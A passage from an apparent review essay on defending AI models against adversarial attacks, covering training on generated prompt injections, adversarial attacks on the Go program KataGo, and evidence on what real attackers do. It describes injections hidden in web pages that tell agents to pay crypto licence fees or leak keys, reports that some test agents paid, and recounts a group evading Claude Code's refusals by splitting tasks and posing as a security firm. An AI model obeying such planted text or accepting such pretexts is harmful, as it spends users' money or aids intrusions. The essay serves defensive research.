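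He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a different training method. The larger collection did worse in two of these settings, by one task and by two, and better by one task in the third. If collection size made no difference, the larger one would still do worse in at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time, so this is weak evidence that it's worse. The Qwen model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 53 of 97 against 59, and an agent that gets less done gives an injection fewer chances. The study therefore doesn't show that collecting more attacks weakens a defender, but it does show that a collection two-thirds larger can bring no visible benefit. That is reason enough to distrust a vendor who advertises how many attacks it has collected. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests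 asking how many distinct techniques the testing covered.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a separate study with a similar result. Adding generated attacks to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The generated attacks had clustered around two templates. *AutoPI* also describes a case at Anthropic, where training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text the user had pasted. Even an adaptive search can miss a technique. In a test at Google, a Gemini model withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

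PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, tries to reward new techniques directly. A language model describes how each successful injection works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program condenses these descriptions into 32 basic techniques. When a new attack arrives, another model scores from 0 to 1 how fully the known techniques explain it, and the attacker earns

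bonus = success × (1 − explained share),

where success is 1 or 0. A reworded old trick earns almost nothing extra, while a working attack that the list explains only a quarter of earns 0.75. Every 25 training steps the program rebuilds the list, so that the attacker cannot live off one discovery.

With the same training method as before, the Qwen model trained on these attacks failed on 8 of the 40 tasks. That is too close to 11 to be conclusive, and the new collection was also the largest of the three. The complete system, which also changes how the defender trains, gave much clearer results. The strongest search, with about 250 attempts per task, succeeded against an undefended OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, on 37 of the 40 tasks, and on 4 after the model was trained. That difference is too large to be luck, even with so few tasks. But the attacker was a language model with only four billion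 parameters, and a stronger one might do far better. He and colleagues also say that nobody has checked their technique scores against human judgement.

### Nine rounds of Go

PIPETTE ran a single round of attack and training. Its designers point out that one round cannot reveal weaknesses that exist only in the hardened model. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied attack and defence for longer, in Go, where the rules are fixed and the winner is undisputed.

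KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022, a program trained to attack it won 97% of their games by getting it to build a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluated as safe. The attacking program was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. People can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, so the weakness looked easy to remove.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training attackers against each one. These attackers could query the defender's network but not see its weights. The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who had already added hand-written examples of the trap to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the current KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. For the third, they built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network, a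 vision transformer, in case the old kind caused the weakness.

| Defence | New attacker wins | Defender's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Same version, different attacker | 65% | 4,096 |
| Examples of both new attacks added, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, last attacker trained further | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, attacker from outside the contest | 81% | 512 |
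| Different kind of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The last column measures how far the program looks ahead, and KataGo already plays above human level at 64. The attacker in the top row used a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering. All the others won with new versions of the ring. These versions look almost the same to a human, but learning to handle one did not teach the program to handle the next.

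The defences worked well against known attackers. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained against, once it had enough search, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The attacker from outside the contest won only 4% of games when KataGo searched eight times as far. But new attackers needed much less computing power than the defender. The outside attacker used less than 5% as much, and the last attacker of the nine rounds used 26%.

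Language models may generalise better than KataGo, because developers can train them to reason about an idea that covers many attacks, such as whether an action serves the user's request. GPT-5.6 resisted stronger attacks than those it trained on, which is some evidence for this. But language models are also harder to defend, because a prompt injection can contain anything, while a Go attacker can only place stones. The 45% success rate against GPT-5.6 Terra, after the attacker trained on that model, closely resembles the pattern in Go. Training on generated attacks seems to carry over well to new wordings of a known technique, and partly to new tasks and stronger attacks from the same source. It carries over worst when the attacker trains again afterwards.

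### What the training costs

Most of the computing power goes into finding attacks. In the nine rounds of Go, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. GPT-Red's training took roughly as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. A company of OpenAI's size can reuse the attacker and spread the cost of training it over many products. A small developer probably can't, and would have to rely on attacks that others collected for a different model.

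The loss of usefulness varies more. OpenAI says it found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6 and no increase in needless refusals. Self-RedTeam's main version answered 80.6% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 99.2% before training, and followed detailed instructions less reliably. In He and colleagues' experiments, the worst case was the small Llama model, which completed 40% of ordinary tasks at first and 15% after learning to copy recorded good behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks.

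Reinforcement learning on the same attacks did less damage, leaving the Llama model at 30%, but the reward was still a poor training signal. The agent received 1 for finishing the user's task without being hijacked and 0 for anything else. An agent that gave up therefore scored the same as one that emailed the user's files to an attacker, and the score didn't show where either had gone wrong.

PIPETTE adds a score for each word the agent writes. It takes the probability that the agent would have written the word if someone had pointed out the injection and told the agent to ignore it, and divides this by the probability if the agent had been told to obey it. The score is the logarithm of the result. A word with a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second scores log 3, or about 1.1, so training makes it more likely. After training with these scores, the Qwen model completed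 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 after training without them and 60 before any training. Differences this small could be luck, but there was no sign of the usual loss. The method works only in training, because the developer must know exactly which words are the attack.

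## What real attackers do to deployed systems

Researchers, prize contestants and programs carried out the attacks described so far. Criminals usually want money, can leave a well-defended target for an easier one, and have no reason to use a clever method when a crude one works. In *Adversarial attacks that matter* (2021), Carlini asked whether researchers had produced any real attacks yet. He looked for work that combined a new idea, a real system and a realistic threat model, and several of the attacks he reviewed lacked at least one of these.

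### Cheap tricks

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined the records of working systems. The group included staff of Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. They argue that attackers mostly guess, relying on simple tricks and knowledge of their trade, and that practitioners therefore give adversarial machine learning a low priority. Practitioners in an earlier survey generally answered "Why do so?" when asked about countermeasures.

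Incident records seemed to support the practitioners. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". But a keyword search could miss relevant reports, because a journalist describing a fooled filter might use neither term.

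They learned more from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector runs several image classifiers on screenshots and sends the pages it can't classify with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022 it sent them 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others just looked unfamiliar, for instance because a company had a new logo.

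The tricks in the 100 pages were simple, and some pages used several. The company's name appeared in an altered style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, 20 used cropping, and 16 left out the company's name. Blurring and cropping make it hard for software to read text in a picture, and phishers have used such methods for decades.

This is good evidence that old tricks still cause problems for a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else. Phishing pages that the detector confidently mistook for harmless ones never reached the analysts, so the sample leaves out the most successful attacks of every kind, and gradient attacks are good at producing confident mistakes. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, which would miss a change of a few steps in a pixel's value. They acknowledge that they cannot prove how an attacker made a page without asking the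 attacker.

### Whole systems and human effort

Another of their case studies describes how Facebook detects spam. Someone who wants to post a spam picture has to get past four layers:

1. The automation layer checks whether a script or bot is acting.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
4. The application layer checks whether the content itself breaks the rules.

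The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer. The first layer would probably stop an attacker who planned to learn from thousands of quick queries. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, and the system may respond by banning the account, removing the post, showing a puzzle or waiting. It may also respond differently to the same post at different times.

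The third case study is a 2021 contest to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but looked the same. Contestants could query the detectors as often as they liked over 42 days, and each query returned a score. Four teams got every page past every detector. Ties went to the team with the fewest queries, so the winning team was the one that used 320, while the other three used 343, 608 and 9,982.

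The winners used the fewest queries, the usual measure of an attacker's effort in research. But they were a team of two who finished on the last day, while the person who came third worked alone and finished on day 12. The finishing dates probably exaggerate the winners' effort, because they deliberately waited to see what others did. They had first planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but switched to carefully changing the pages' code when they saw how few queries the leader had used. A phisher who could query freely would have no reason to take that trouble. The fourth team's automated attack made 31 times as many queries as the winners' but may have taken much less human work.

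Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed the research itself. According to their conference slides, 88 of the 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of those 88 papers, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems. Three papers gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

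They therefore recommend that threat models cover every part of a system, not just the model, and estimate costs for both the attacker and the defender. Companies and academics should work together more, for example through reward schemes for reported flaws. Researchers should also share their code, and their colleagues should learn from mistakes in it rather than assign blame.

An attacker who never computes a gradient may still find the changes that a gradient attack would find. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone could make random changes to a file and keep the best ones, which is much the same procedure as a gradient attack. A white-box test can therefore reveal danger from less sophisticated attackers. How much it overstates that danger depends largely on how many tries those attackers get.

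### How much access outsiders have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) report an anonymous survey, run from April to July 2023, of 271 people who build AI systems. The researchers recruited unpaid participants through social media, personal contacts and professional chat groups. Most of the 43 questions were about participants' backgrounds and projects, including which data, models and outputs outsiders could reach. They then compared the answers with published surveys of attacks.

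About a third of participants (32.8%) said outsiders could send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but could not see the model itself or its training data. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access at all. Only 4.1% allowed the combination that white-box evasion requires, which is access to both the model's internals and its inputs. The number of queries allowed also differed from what researchers tend to assume:

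| Queries an outsider can make | Share of participants | Published black-box evasion attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | n/a |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | n/a |
| No answer | 19.1% | n/a |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a middle range of query limits that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, but an attack that needs only a few dozen could reach up to 44% of the systems. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search often needed only a few dozen.

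The gap is wider for poisoning. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of participants took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might plant examples, and only 6.6% said outsiders could reach the training data directly. However, nearly half fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, so an attacker could tamper with the original model instead.

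These descriptions come from practitioners, so they cover only the kinds of access that practitioners know about. Someone who steals a copy of the model gets white-box access, whatever access the company intended to give. The sample leans towards Europe and North America. The researchers also left out people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results are of little use for understanding attacks on AI agents that browse the web. An outsider can attack such an agent without an account with the company, using only a web page that the agent will read.

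### Prompt injections on the open web

Instructions planted in public web pages leave better evidence than attacks on a private filter, because anyone can search the pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, about one page in 100,000. Most of the injections followed a few templates. About 70% were in parts of a page's code that a browser does not display, such as comments, so the people who planted them meant them for machines.

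Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. It first searched for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to classify each passage by its purpose and whether it looked out of place, and people checked the results.

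Many of the real injections were pranks, requests to add context to a summary, or attempts to promote a business. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete the reader's files, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. The number classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google's report doesn't give the total, so the rise could represent very few pages.

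The security company Forcepoint also searched for stock phrases. Its findings included an attempt to obtain secret keys and a page with complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites, and took this as a sign that the people writing them were using shared tools.

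An injection on a web page shows that someone attempted an attack, but not that any agent obeyed. The security company Zscaler came closer to checking this when it examined a site that offered a fake software library for programmers. Hidden text on the site told AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payments of the amount the site requested. Zscaler then tried the page on its own test agent with 26 language models, and four of them paid. No other agents are known to have paid.

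*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. This is evidence that criminals are interested in the attacks, but not that the attacks succeed.

Jailbreaks are harder for outsiders to observe because they happen in private conversations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group got around the model's refusals with two tricks that required no optimiser. It divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and claimed to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its own service, which it could not have done if the group had run a downloadable model on its own computers.

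### From "not observed" to "not a threat"

The search methods behind these reports would make real attackers look unsophisticated even if they were not. A search for stock phrases would miss an injection disguised as an ordinary item on a to-do list, which is the kind a careful attacker would write. The phishing sample has a similar bias. Google acknowledges that its method may miss uncommon wording and that its archive leaves out most social media.

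Attackers may also have had little to gain until recently. Google notes that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even when an injection worked. An agent that can pay bills and run commands is a much better target than a chatbot that only summarises pages.

Attacks are also becoming easier to develop. In a conference poster by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark takes more effort than optimising an adversarial example. He gave this as an explanation for the small number of attacks in 2022. Agents that write attack programs now do some of that engineering, which is a reason to expect more attacks.

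None of this proves that sophisticated attacks are common. Undetected attacks could explain any lack of evidence, and someone could have given the same warning every year since 2013. Gartner's forecast is a useful caution. But incentives and costs have now moved in the attackers' favour, and people can measure both.

### The case against preparing for the worst

Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) argue that protection against an all-powerful attacker is unattainable, and that a defence should instead raise the cost of an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) goes further for network intrusion detectors. It considers most defences against gradient attacks expensive and of little benefit there, because outsiders can't see the detectors' gradients or freely query them, and many altered inputs would not be valid network traffic. For phishing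 detectors, *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) concludes that robustness depends on what it costs an attacker to change the features the detector uses, not on the model's complexity.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the argument into a calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a robust one is less accurate by *z*, and a share *p* of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth having only when

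*z* < *A* × *p*.

If accuracy is 95% and one input in a hundred is an attack, a robust model is worth using only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. The defended image classifiers that Bunzel compared with ordinary ones lost 7.6 points on average, so they would not be worth using under these conditions.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

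*z* < *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

At *k* = 10, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points, and the average defended classifier becomes worth having. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. But their assumption about the robust model is generous, since even the best defended image classifiers misclassify attacked images much more often than unaltered ones. Training a robust model also costs extra.

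Raff and colleagues estimate, from their own judgement, that *p* is close to zero for white-box attacks and for poisoning at an average company, and that black-box evasion is realistic. Of the eight well-known attacks they examined, most from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, only one was clearly a crime with a large loss. In that case, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. In-person registration or a fingerprint check would probably have helped more than a robust face recogniser. But Raff and colleagues excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, so these eight cannot show how often simple attacks succeed.

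They advise most companies to try cheaper measures first, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, retraining regularly, and checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products. They also found robust models useful for antivirus software, because anyone can buy a copy and study it.

This advice is sensible for a company deciding what to spend on an ordinary classifier. It applies poorly to agents that read untrusted text and can spend money, because an attacker needs little access and a single error can be very expensive. The advice also doesn't rule out worst-case research. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest way in once companies have improved the rest of their security, and they value the research for what it reveals about how models learn.

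### Whom a published attack helps

Nasr and colleagues attacked published defences to find out whether they worked, and the main reason to publish the results is to let others know. Without those results, a company that had bought a filter because it stopped nearly every static attack would have gone on trusting it. Publication also lets others check the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences. Its developers had released the code, which allowed other researchers to find some of the flaws in its evaluation.

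The same publication can help a criminal, but how much depends on what the researchers release. A paper that explains why a defence fails still leaves an attacker with most of the engineering to do, whereas a trained attacking model such as GPT-Red does much of it for them. If Berlin is right about what makes attacks expensive, releasing such a model would remove the cost that has discouraged attackers most. But withholding it deprives small developers who cannot afford to train an attacker of a good test. The model's developer could reduce that loss by running the tests for them or by sharing individual attacks with the companies affected.

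There is little direct evidence about whether published attack research helps attackers or defenders more. Google found few injections that used the data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted this research on a large scale. This is somewhat reassuring about the first year or so after publication, though the search may have missed some injections. The phishers in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample did not need recent research because their tricks were decades old.

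Publishing an attack does not guarantee that defenders will learn from it either. Researchers got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding strings of text that the product associated with harmless programs. Lowd and Meek had described much the same trick against spam filters in 2005. Despite years of published papers on such attacks, Cylance's developers made changes only after the researchers told them about the weakness.
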